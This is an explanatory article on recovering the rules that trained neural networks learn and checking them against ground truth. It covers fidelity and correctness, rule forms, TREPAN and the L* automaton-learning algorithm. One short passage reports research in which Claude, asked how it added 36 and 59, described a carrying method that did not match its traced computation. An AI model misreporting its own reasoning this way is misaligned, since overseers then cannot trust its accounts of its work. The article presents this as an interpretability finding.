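# Extracting the rules a trained model has learned, and checking whether they are correct

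## What a learned rule is, and why right answers do not reveal it

Rule extraction means recovering, from a trained machine-learning model, an explicit statement of how its outputs depend on its inputs. The statement may be a condition, a formula, a program or anything else that a person or a computer can apply to new cases. Rule extraction is needed because of how developers build these models. A programmer writes the instructions for ordinary software, but a deep-learning model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, learns from examples and uses patterns that nobody coded by hand.

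*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988. Researchers published heavily on rule extraction in the 1990s, lost interest, and recently returned to it as networks spread into medicine and finance. Most of the methods in the review suit small networks.

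Checking a model's answers isn't enough to establish what rule it has learned, as a small task shows. Three switches can each be on or off, and the right answer is "yes" when at least two are on. This rule is the ground truth, because it defines the right answer for every input. Suppose a model has instead learned to output "yes" when *exactly* two are on.

| Switches on | Number of such inputs | Right answer | Model's answer |
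|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | no | no |
| One | 3 | no | no |
| Two | 3 | yes | yes |
| Three | 1 | yes | no |

The model is right on seven of the eight inputs. If the test omits the eighth input, where all three switches are on, the model gets a perfect score.

### How training produces a rule

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) mainly uses ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights and biases do not change after training, but the units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

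The switch task needs only two units between input and output. Each switch counts as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and s is the sum. The first unit computes h₁ = ReLU(s − 1), the second computes h₂ = ReLU(s − 2), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". This network computes "exactly two". With two switches on, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1. With all three on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 0. With fewer than two on, both units and the output are 0.

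Changing the weight on h₂ from −2 to −1 makes the output 2 − 1 = 1 when all three switches are on, and leaves every other output the same. With only that one weight changed, the network now computes the right rule, "at least two".

Training sets those numbers. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in an example, and measures the gap between the output and the right answer with a loss function, such as the square of the difference. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the process over many examples.

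When all three switches are on, the faulty switch network outputs 2 + w, where w is the weight on h₂. The output should be 1, so the loss is (1 + w)². At w = −2, the loss is 1 and its slope is −2. A training step on this input with a step size of 0.1 moves w to −1.8 and reduces the loss to 0.64. If the other weights stay fixed, further steps move w towards −1, and the fault disappears.

But suppose the training examples never include that input. On the other seven, h₂ is 0, so w has no effect on the output and training leaves it at its starting value. The network gets all seven right, but its answer on the eighth depends on the value w happened to start with.

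Language models run on a larger kind of network called a transformer. It splits text into short pieces (tokens) and turns each one into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates those lists, first with an "attention" step that brings in information from other positions in the text, then with units much like the ones above. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model performs billions of computations for each word, and describes its strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In a network that large, nobody will find the equivalent of the −2 just by looking.

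### In what sense a network has a rule

The rule "exactly two" describes what the switch network's few weights do together. No part of the network contains those words or a symbol for them.

A system can behave in accordance with a rule without having the rule stored in it, as Rumelhart and McClelland argued in 1986 in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. Young children who have been saying "came" correctly start to say "comed", and they will produce "ricked" as the past tense of an invented verb "rick". Many took this as proof that children had acquired a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network on pairs of verb roots and past tenses, with no rule stored anywhere in it. The network came to behave in accordance with the rule, and its learning followed the general course of children's learning. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a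 rule even though the wax balls that press on each other to form it contain no statement of that rule.

Quine (1972), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished two senses in which behaviour can follow a rule. Behaviour *fits* a rule whenever the rule truly describes it. A rule *guides* behaviour only when it is among the causes, which for Quine required someone who knows the rule and can state it. The switch network fits the rule "exactly two", but the rule could never guide it in Quine's sense. People who study networks usually want something in between, a rule that describes the outputs along with evidence that its steps match steps in the calculation.

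Anthropic traced how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but it is not the computation the researchers found.

Wurm gives an exact definition of a rule in terms of outputs alone. A rule has a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output, and it applies to a network only if the conclusion holds for *every* input that meets the condition. "If at least two switches are on, the output is yes" does not apply to the faulty network, because one input is an exception. "If exactly two are on, the output is yes" does apply, and it is also true of the ground truth. It becomes a wrong rule only when someone adds "and otherwise no". A partial rule can therefore be true of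 a model without covering the inputs on which the model fails.

Checking the definition on three switches takes eight runs, but checking it on thirty takes over a billion. Wurm proved that the general problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no method can be fast on every network if P and NP differ, as is widely conjectured.

### Fidelity and correctness

El Mekkaoui and colleagues define two standards for judging an extracted rule. Correctness is how well the rule's answers match the true answers, and fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well they match the network's answers.

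"Exactly two" has fidelity 8/8 and correctness 7/8, while "at least two" has fidelity 7/8 and correctness 8/8. An analyst who knew the task and saw only the seven easy inputs would naturally write down "at least two", which describes the task perfectly but gives the wrong output for the model on the eighth input.

Which score matters depends on what the rule is for. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) takes up an older argument that rule extraction has two distinct uses, explaining the reasoning behind a model's predictions and supplying a readable predictor to use on its own. Someone auditing the switch model needs "exactly two", because that rule contains the fault the auditor is looking for. Someone who just wants a working switch-reader is better off with "at least two". The method in *NN2Rules* (2022) is at one extreme. It converts a whole network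 into a list of rules that agrees with the network on every input, including those the network gets wrong, so the two have exactly the same accuracy on test data.

A good score on one standard also does not determine the score on the other. For yes-or-no answers, let d be the share of inputs on which the rule and the model differ, and m the share on which the model is wrong. The rule is right wherever it differs from a wrong model, so its error rate lies between |d − m| and d + m. For "at least two", d and m are both 1/8, and the disagreement and the model's error fall on the same input, so the rule makes no errors. If a rule matches a model on 99% of inputs and the model is right on 99%, the rule could be right on anything from 98% to 100%.

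### How many rules fit the same answers

Each of the eight switch settings could have "yes" or "no" as its answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each setting tested halves the number of rules that remain. After seven tests, two remain, "at least two" and "exactly two". In general, k untested settings leave 2ᵏ yes-or-no rules that agree with everything seen so far. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and testing 1,000 of them still leaves 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million.

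Saul Kripke raised a version of this problem in his discussion of Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Kripke invented "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has never dealt with larger numbers, all their past answers fit both rules. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about that person makes it true that they meant addition. The question about a network's outputs is easier, because its weights determine what it will do on every input. In the three-switch example, we can find out by running the network with all three switches on. The only obstacle is that realistic tasks have far too many inputs to run.

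In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied why networks work at all on inputs they never saw. Each input was in effect a setting of seven on/off switches, so there were 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of these inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion rules (2⁶⁴) fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picks among these rules at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, because exactly half of the rules give "yes" on any one of those inputs.

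The trained networks did much better than that when the true rule was simple. To find out why, the researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rules came up. Simple rules, meaning those with a short description, turned up vastly more often than complicated ones. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with complexity, and this preference was strong enough to cancel the growth. When they drew the starting weights from a wider range, the preference weakened, and the networks still fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse on new inputs. (The journal version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), dropped the question mark.)

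The design of a network can even force the right rule. Suppose the switch network had a single unit that outputs "yes" when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold t, and suppose it is right on the seven inputs. Then t is at least 0, because the answer with all switches off is "no". Each pair of weights adds up to more than t, because the answer with two switches on is "yes". Adding the three pairs counts every weight twice, so all three weights together exceed 1.5t, which is at least t. The network must therefore output "yes" with all three switches on, so it cannot represent "exactly two".

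This gives some reason to think that right answers point to the right rule, but I would not rely on it heavily, because a preference for simple rules can still lead a model to a wrong one.

 

Mingard and colleagues found that the rule a strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the true one, and that all their networks did badly on very complex targets. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* concludes that when engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a simple solution that scores well, even on examples held back from training, most likely relies on a shortcut that will fail when the data change.

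### The arithmetic of random tests

Developers cannot test a model on every input, so they hold back a sample of examples and report the test accuracy, which is the share the model answers correctly. A rule that is wrong on a share e of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

For the switch model, e is 1/8. Eight random draws, with repeats allowed, miss the fault (7/8)⁸ = 34% of the time, and it takes 23 draws to push that below 5%. Rarer faults take many more tests to catch. A rule that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and getting that down to 5% takes roughly 3,000 tests. As a rule of thumb, reducing the chance of missing a fault to 5% takes 3/e tests.

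The 37% is the chance that a faulty rule passes. The chance that a rule which has passed is faulty also depends on how common faulty rules were before the test. If half of all candidate models had this fault and the other half had none, about 27% of those with a perfect score would be faulty.

This also assumes that the tester draws from the same inputs the model will receive in use. If the tester's source never produces the case with all three switches on, then e is zero on the test inputs, and the model will pass any number of tests. This is probably the more serious problem in practice, because training and test examples often come from the same collection and so have the same gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

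### Right and wrong answers, right and wrong rules

An answer can be right or wrong, and so can the rule behind it, which gives four combinations.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Right rule** | "At least two", applied properly | "At least two", with a slip in applying it |
| **Wrong rule** | "Exactly two", with two switches on | "Exactly two", with all three on |

If a model has learned a wrong rule, a wrong answer is the most useful result a tester can get. This counterexample proves that the fault exists and shows where it is. Training on it also supplies the missing gradient needed to correct the faulty weight.

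A wrong rule that yields a right answer raises the test score and gives training nothing to correct. In the procedure Rumelhart and McClelland used, a unit whose output already matches the target keeps its weights, so a wrong rule can survive as long as its answers are right. A historical example is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to the questioner's involuntary movements. Hans gave 50 right answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner and 2 out of 35 when he could not.

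A model can have learned the right rule and still give a wrong answer when chance or a long chain of steps comes between the two. This cannot happen in a network that always gives the same output for the same input. Units in the past-tense network switched on with a certain probability, so the network could respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and language models usually pick their words with some randomness too. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports research in which models got the intermediate reasoning right and the answer wrong, as well as the reverse. When a model has the rule but slips in applying it, the remedy is a second run or a calculator, since retraining would only teach it a rule it already has.

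In the remaining case, the model has learned the right rule and gives the right answer. On the test record, this looks the same as a model that has learned the wrong rule, "exactly two", and is tested with two switches on. The two rules give different answers only on inputs that nobody tested.

Researchers disagree about how much that difference matters. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose own group has found puzzle-solving models using surface shortcuts, asks for "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do. Mitchell grants that it depends on the case: AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out, and it seems to work.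 Much depends on how easily an answer can be checked. A mathematical proof that passes a proof checker is correct whatever rule produced it, so Bubeck's attitude carries little risk there. The truth about a medical diagnosis may emerge months later or never, so a doctor has to decide whether to trust the model's next answer before anyone can check it. The model's right answers on other patients don't settle the question, because many different rules could have produced them.

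## Choosing the form of the rule and the standard to judge it by

Before looking at a model's answers, an analyst who wants to recover its rule has to choose what form of rule to look for and what standard to judge it by. An extraction method searches only among rules of the form its designers chose, so the form limits what the search can find. The analyst's access to the model limits which methods will work. The analyst also has to decide what counts as the truth before calling the extracted rule correct.

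### One rule in five forms

Call the three switches A, B and C. Written as if-then rules, "at least two of three" becomes:

- If A and B are on, answer yes.
- If A and C are on, answer yes.
- If B and C are on, answer yes.
- Otherwise, answer no.

A tester can check each line separately. To check the first, the tester turns A and B on, tries C on and off, and sees whether the model outputs "yes" both times (the faulty switch model doesn't). But the list of lines can get long. "At least five of ten" takes 252 lines, one for each set of five switches, and few readers would notice that together they just count how many switches are on.

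If-then rules about named inputs also cannot express "every" or "any". In Sudoku, for example, one sentence can say that any two cells in the same row, column or box must hold different digits. Without "any", that sentence becomes 7,290 separate conditions, one for each digit and each pair of cells that share a row, column or box. First-order rules can express "every" and "any". *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules of this kind.

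An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of N listed conditions hold, so the switch rule is 2-of-{A, B, C}. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, arrived at this form after noticing that four if-then rules from one unit shared a pattern and could be replaced by a single 3-of-4 rule. Setting M equal to N gives "and", and setting M to 1 gives "or". Wurm also allows "exactly" and "at most", so the right switch rule and the faulty one differ by a single word. Because an M-of-N rule counts all its conditions equally, one such rule over the switches cannot express "A is on, and so is B or C", where A matters more than the others. An oblique rule, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can express this as 2A + B + C ≥ 3.

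A decision tree tests one switch at a time:

- A is on: look at B. If B is on, answer yes. If B is off, answer yes only if C is on.
- A is off: look at B. If B is off, answer no. If B is on, answer yes only if C is on.

Each input follows one path through a decision tree to one answer, so the tree cannot give conflicting answers or leave an input out. A tree is also the easiest form for explaining a single answer, since the path is the explanation. However, it obscures symmetry between conditions. This tree starts with A only because some condition has to come first, and a tree for the symmetric rule "at least five of ten" has 462 endpoints.

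A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads its input one symbol at a time.

| State | If the next switch is on | If the next switch is off | Answer if the input ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on so far | Go to "one on" | Stay | no |
| One on so far | Go to "two or more on" | Stay | no |
| Two or more on | Stay | Stay | yes |

The faulty rule, "exactly two", needs a fourth state for "three or more", where the answer returns to "no". "At least five of ten" needs only six states. Unlike the forms above, the automaton also gives an answer when there are more than three switches. A fast algorithm can check whether two automata agree on every input of every length.

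No finite automaton can tell whether more than half the switches are on in rows of every length, because longer rows need more states to track the difference between the on and off counts. Nor can one match nested brackets with no limit on depth, for the same reason. For nested structure, researchers use tree automata, which read branching structures instead of sequences. Barbot and colleagues used them in 2021 to extract grammars from recurrent networks, and *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) continues that work.

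The last form is a program, here the single line `sum(switches) >= 2`. Programs can express anything a computer can calculate, including `sum(switches) > len(switches) / 2`, which means "more than half". These two programs agree on all eight inputs with three switches, but with five switches they disagree on the 10 of 32 inputs that have exactly two switches on. Unlike the if-then rules, each program also covers longer rows, so an analyst who chooses one is making a claim about those rows. Because programs can express so much, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always agree.

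Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, chose programs for this reason. Other researchers had described transformers with circuits, which are maps of the parts of a network that produce some behaviour, but a circuit usually holds only for inputs of a particular length. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues often recovered short programs, including one that finds the majority symbol by tallying, from small transformers that kept working on longer inputs than they had trained on. They recovered none from models that failed on longer inputs, so a form can suit a task without suiting every model trained on it.

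### Using the answers or taking the network apart

The usual classification of extraction methods comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). It compares methods on the form and quality of their rules, the computation they require, whether they need a special kind of network or training, and their "translucency", meaning how much they use the network's internal workings. Translucency is the part that later surveys mostly kept. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods find a rule for each unit and then combine the rules. Eclectic methods use the internal workings but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

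*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, a well-known pedagogical method that queries the network and builds a decision tree from its answers. A method like this works on any model, and it may be the only option when a company offers its model through an online service and keeps the weights private.

In the switch network, the first unit is above zero when at least two switches are on. The second is above zero only when all three are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the first. The network therefore says "yes" only when exactly two switches are on. Taking the network apart lets the analyst find this fault without running the network on the input that triggers it, whereas a pedagogical method can confirm the fault only by trying that input.

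*NN2Rules* reports a similar gap on a standard dataset. The researchers trained a small network to judge whether a car was acceptable from its price and technical features, then fitted a simplified version of TREPAN to the network's answers on the training examples. The resulting tree matched the network on 95.1% of test cases, but on only 38.5% of the cases the network got wrong. Because the task has two possible answers, the tree was right wherever it failed to reproduce a mistake, so anyone who read it to learn about the network's faults would have missed most of them. The complete rules taken from the weights reproduced every mistake. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 13 mistakes, so the exact value of 38.5% means little. The full TREPAN also queries new inputs, which might have helped.

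Looking inside the model has its own difficulties. A unit with n on/off inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations to search, so most methods simplify the problem. Towell and Shavlik, for example, assumed that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. The rules may also be stated in terms of hidden units, which mean nothing to a reader until someone connects them to the input. For an image classifier, Geng and colleagues found the image regions that each hidden condition depended on and had a person name what they showed. One resulting rule identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears, though these names are that person's interpretation of the regions.

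Recent surveys still use the old division but are more critical of it. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) drops the eclectic class and counts any method that looks inside the model as decompositional. Nearly half of the 132 methods it covers are pedagogical. It also separates a rule's shape (a list, a tree, a table) from what its statements can express, and finds that most methods produce lists of simple if-then statements. The reviewers could find and run software for only 27 of the 132 methods, so availability may decide the choice of method before theory does.

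El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that translucency does not show how a method builds its rules. They regroup the methods by technique, such as searching through candidate rules and testing them, fitting a simpler model, or measuring how much each input matters. Classifying by translucency separates TREPAN from a method called DeepRED, as *Bern2Edge* (2026) still does, although both fit decision trees. TREPAN fits one tree to the outputs of the whole network, while DeepRED fits trees layer by layer. Grouping by technique is more useful for choosing a method, but which methods are available still depends first on whether the network's weights are accessible.

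### What counts as the truth

The switch task has a complete specification, because "at least two are on" determines the correct answer for every input, just as the rules of Sudoku determine whether any completed grid is valid. Under a complete specification, one counterexample proves an extracted rule wrong, regardless of what anyone intended. The analyst may also be able to prove the rule right, by testing every input or by a mathematical argument.

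For other tasks the practical standard is a reference solver, a trusted program that computes the answers. If the task is to find a shortest route through a maze, the solver can produce a route for any maze, so the analyst can test the rule on as many mazes as needed. Matching the solver doesn't prove the rule correct, because the solver may have bugs that the rule reproduces. A different route isn't necessarily an error, and since a maze can have several shortest routes and the solver returns only one, the fair comparison is between the lengths of the routes.

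For many puzzles, the designer's intention is the only standard for judging a rule. For example, a designer who had doubling in mind expects 2, 4, 8 to be followed by 16. A solver who adds 2, then 4, then 6 gets 14, and that rule also fits the given numbers. The analyst needs the designer's statement of the rule or more examples from the designer to conclude that the second rule is unintended. Even then, the analyst cannot call it false in the way that "exactly two" is false of the switch task.

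Some tasks also have several correct methods. In the switch task, "at most one switch is off" always gives the same answer as "at least two are on". *Weights to Code* (2026) reports that built-in biases in a transformer's design can steer extraction towards "alternative but equivalent executable programs". An extracted program can therefore differ from the textbook one and still be correct. The analyst should compare the two programs' outputs, but matching outputs don't show which method the model uses.

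To test whether an extraction method finds the steps a model actually takes, researchers need models whose inner workings they already know. They can make such models by writing a RASP program and compiling it into a transformer's weights, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does. The extraction should then return the compiled program, even though that program may solve its task badly. I would treat success on these models as a minimum requirement, because a compiled transformer contains only the parts its program needs, which is rarely true of a trained one.

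### Coverage, consistency and size

Fidelity and correctness compare a rule with something outside it. A set of rules also has qualities of its own.

Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. It should be measured alongside accuracy, because a rule set can avoid errors by applying to few inputs or none. The rule "If A and B are on, answer yes" is never wrong about the switch task, but it covers only two of the eight inputs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes rules extracted from GPT-2 small, an early language model. These rules predict when a feature, a chosen pattern in the activations, will appear. One type, the skip-gram rule, links an earlier word to a later one, such as "if" followed at some distance by "then". The researchers measured precision, the share of a rule's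 predictions that come true, and gave a rule that predicted nothing a perfect score of 1. So they also measured recall, the share of the feature's actual appearances that the rules predict. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers tended to need more.

Adding the rule "otherwise, answer no" raises coverage to 100%. That rule is also a claim about every input the other rules don't cover, and the analyst may not have tested any of those inputs.

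A rule set is consistent, in Wurm's sense, if some network could obey all its rules at once. (El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "consistent" to mean that rules extracted after separate training runs make the same predictions.) For example, "if A and B are on, answer yes" and "if C is off, answer no" conflict when A and B are on and C is off. The usual fix is to order the rules and use the first one that applies. This removes every conflict, but the second rule now means "if C is off, and A and B are not both on, answer no". A reader has to keep the first 39 rules in mind to understand the fortieth.

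Wurm proved that when a ReLU network's inputs can be any real numbers, a finite, consistent set of if-then, M-of-N or oblique rules can fix its exact output on every input only if that output is constant. The rules' finitely many conditions divide the inputs into regions, and a non-constant output varies inside at least one of them. Rearranging the outputs slightly within that region breaks no rule, so the rules do not fix them. This limit does not apply to on/off inputs, because a long enough list of rules can cover every possible input.

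The length of that list is the usual obstacle. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the complete *NN2Rules* list has 12,802 rules. Keeping only the 553 that apply to at least one training example still gives 99.2% fidelity. On the car network, the same cut removes 19 of 182 rules, but fidelity falls to 94.5% overall and to 53.8% on the examples the network misclassifies. An auditor should therefore be slow to delete rules just because they apply to no training example.

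Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measure this trade-off between accuracy and length. They define the length of an M-of-N rule as its length when written out as if-then conditions, which is M times the number of ways to choose M items from N. For one unit in an image classifier, a 5-of-13 rule had an error of 0.025% and a length of 6,435, while a 3-of-4 rule had an error of 0.043% and a length of 12. A single condition had an error of 0.13%. Most people would choose the 3-of-4 rule. But that unit was an easy case, and in the inner layers of deep networks they often found no rule that was both short and accurate.

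Huang and colleagues faced the same choice with programs. Under one simplifying assumption, an exact RASP translation of a transformer always exists, but its size grows exponentially with the size of the network. They therefore prune it and accept any program that matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. A pruned program could meet that threshold and still miss a fault that affects one input in twenty, so it is better evidence of the model's general method than of its exceptions.

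### Matching the form to the model and the task

These are starting points, and an analyst may have to try another form if the first yields only long or inaccurate rules. Automata appear under "answers only" because researchers have extracted them even from transformers they treated as black boxes, as *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts.

| Access to the model | Task | Form to try first | Main limitation |
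|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A fixed set of on/off or multiple-choice inputs | Decision tree | Can miss faults on inputs nobody tried |
| Answers only | Sequences of any length, with limited counting | Finite automaton | Cannot keep an unlimited count |
| Answers only | Nested structure, such as brackets | Tree automaton or grammar | Harder to read than a finite automaton |
| Answers only | Puzzles with an intended rule | Short program | Several programs may fit the examples |
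| Weights and activations | A small network with on/off inputs | M-of-N rule for each unit, then combined | The number of combinations grows quickly |
| Weights and activations | Image classification | If-then or first-order rules about visual parts | A person has to name the parts |
| Weights and activations | A small transformer on an algorithmic task | RASP program | May fail if the model cannot handle longer inputs |
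| Weights and activations | A language model on ordinary text | Skip-gram and similar rules for single features | Describes parts of the model, not the whole |

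## Extracting a rule from the model's answers to chosen inputs

A trained model gives an answer for any input of the right format, including inputs that appear in no dataset. In extraction by query, a program chooses inputs, records the model's answers and builds a rule from them. Researchers call a model used this way an oracle. Unlike a fixed test set, querying lets the program pick an input on which two candidate rules differ, such as all three switches on in the switch task.

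### Growing a decision tree from queries

Decision-tree programs divide the training examples at every split, so the splits near the bottom of the tree rest on very few examples. Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, generates additional examples and has the network label them. For a branch that covers only patients over 60 with chest pain, it generates more patients who meet both conditions. In the published experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, before choosing each split. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some generated patients may combine features that never occur together in real patients.

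TREPAN scores each branch of the tree by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, and splits the highest-scoring branch first. For example, it splits a branch that receives 10% of inputs with 50% disagreement (a score of 0.05) before one that receives 40% of inputs with 10% disagreement (0.04). Each split is an M-of-N rule. TREPAN searches for this rule by starting from the best single condition and adding conditions one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one.

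On four datasets, trees with at most 15 splits matched their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that a standard program, C4.5, had grown from the training data alone (81.8% against 71.0% for diagnosing heart disease). The trees varied more in how many of the networks' mistakes they reproduced. In recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, the network was right on 90.6% of cases and the tree on 87.6%, and the two agreed on 85.7%. Because the task has only two possible answers, it follows from these figures that the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives 83% for a dataset of votes in Congress.

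TREPAN needs a fixed list of features. It cannot express a rule about strings, meaning sequences of symbols, of every length.

### How L* builds an automaton

L* (pronounced "L-star"), which Dana Angluin published in 1987, recovers a finite automaton using two kinds of query. A *membership query* submits one string and gets back "yes" or "no". An *equivalence query* submits a whole automaton and gets back either a confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton and the oracle differ. Membership queries alone are not enough, because infinitely many automata with different rules agree with any finite set of answers, according to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw. Equivalence queries alone would eventually work, since a program could propose every possible automaton in turn, but this would take far too long.

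L* has to work out which beginnings of strings lead to the same state. Two beginnings do so if no continuation ever makes the answers differ. If the rule is "the number of 1s is even", then "1" and "100" lead to the same state, because whatever comes next, both resulting strings get the same answer. L* keeps its evidence in an *observation table* with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. Each cell holds the oracle's answer to the beginning followed by the continuation. The algorithm runs as follows:

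1. Start with the empty string as the only beginning and the only continuation. Add an extra row for each beginning extended by one symbol, and fill in the cells with membership queries.
2. If two beginnings have identical rows, but adding the same symbol to both gives rows that differ, the two cannot be the same state. Add a continuation that separates them. When no such pair is left, the table is *consistent*.
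3. If an extended beginning has a row that matches no existing beginning, it leads to a new state. Add it to the beginnings and query its own extensions. When no such row is left, the table is *closed*.
4. Build the hypothesis automaton, with one state for each distinct row. Its answer in each state is the entry under the empty continuation, and the extended rows show where each symbol leads.
5. Make an equivalence query. If it returns a counterexample, add that string and all its beginnings to the table and go back to step 2.

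For example, the rule might be that a string of 0s and 1s must contain an even number of 1s. The empty string contains no 1s, and zero is even, so the answer is "yes". The answer is also "yes" for "0", but "no" for "1". No existing beginning has the row "no", so the table is not closed. L* adds "1" to the beginnings and queries "10" (no) and "11" (yes).

| | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| **Beginnings** | |
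| (empty) | yes |
| 1 | no |
| **Extended beginnings** | |
| 0 | yes |
| 10 | no |
| 11 | yes |

The table is now closed and consistent. It has two distinct rows, so the hypothesis has two states.

| State | If the next symbol is 0 | If the next symbol is 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s so far | Stay | Go to "odd" | yes |
| Odd number of 1s so far | Stay | Go to "even" | no |

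Five membership queries have produced an automaton that is correct for strings of every length, and the equivalence query finds nothing wrong with it.

Now suppose that the model has learned a faulty rule and outputs "yes" only for strings with no 1s or exactly two. It gives the same answers to those five strings, so L* proposes the same two-state automaton. This time a thorough equivalence query returns a counterexample such as "1111", for which the automaton outputs "yes" and the model outputs "no". L* adds "11", "111" and "1111" to the beginnings. The beginnings "1" and "111" now have the same row, but adding a 1 to each gives "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, so L* adds the continuation "1". The empty string and "11" still have the same row, but adding "11" to each gives "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, so L* also adds the continuation "11".

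| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | Followed by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 11 | yes | no | no |
| 111 | no | no | no |

"1111" has the same row as "111", so there are four distinct rows. The new four-state automaton counts "none, one, two, three or more" and matches the faulty model exactly.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) proved the algorithm's guarantees for a working program in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, with a computer checking every step of the proof. L* always finishes if some finite automaton describes the oracle's answers and every counterexample is genuine, because each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest automaton that describes the oracle. The final automaton is certain to be correct only if the equivalence query never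 misses a difference. According to the version of Angluin's theorem in *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025), the running time of L* is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

These guarantees assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same string. A language model that generates text with some randomness breaks that assumption unless the analyst turns the randomness off.

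### Replacing the equivalence query

A neural network can label a string but cannot confirm that an automaton is correct. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) describes how engineers approximate the equivalence query with systematic tests when the system under study is a black box. Mascherbauer and Aichernig's demonstration uses 500 random strings of ten letters for each equivalence query, but random strings can easily miss a rare difference between the automaton and the system.

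*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) presents a better extraction method for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each symbol. A small classifier turns the final vector into "yes" or "no". The network is therefore a kind of automaton with a potentially infinite number of states.

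Their method makes a second, rougher automaton by dividing the space of state vectors into regions and treating each region as one state. At the start there is a single region. The program then explores this rough automaton and the L* hypothesis in parallel, feeding both the same strings, shortest first, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the hypothesis give different answers to a string. That string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
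- Two strings end in the same region but in different states of the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis has no redundant states, some continuation must separate those two states. The program adds it to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either one, L* gets a counterexample. If the network agrees with the hypothesis on both, the region was too coarse, and the program splits it in two and starts exploring again.

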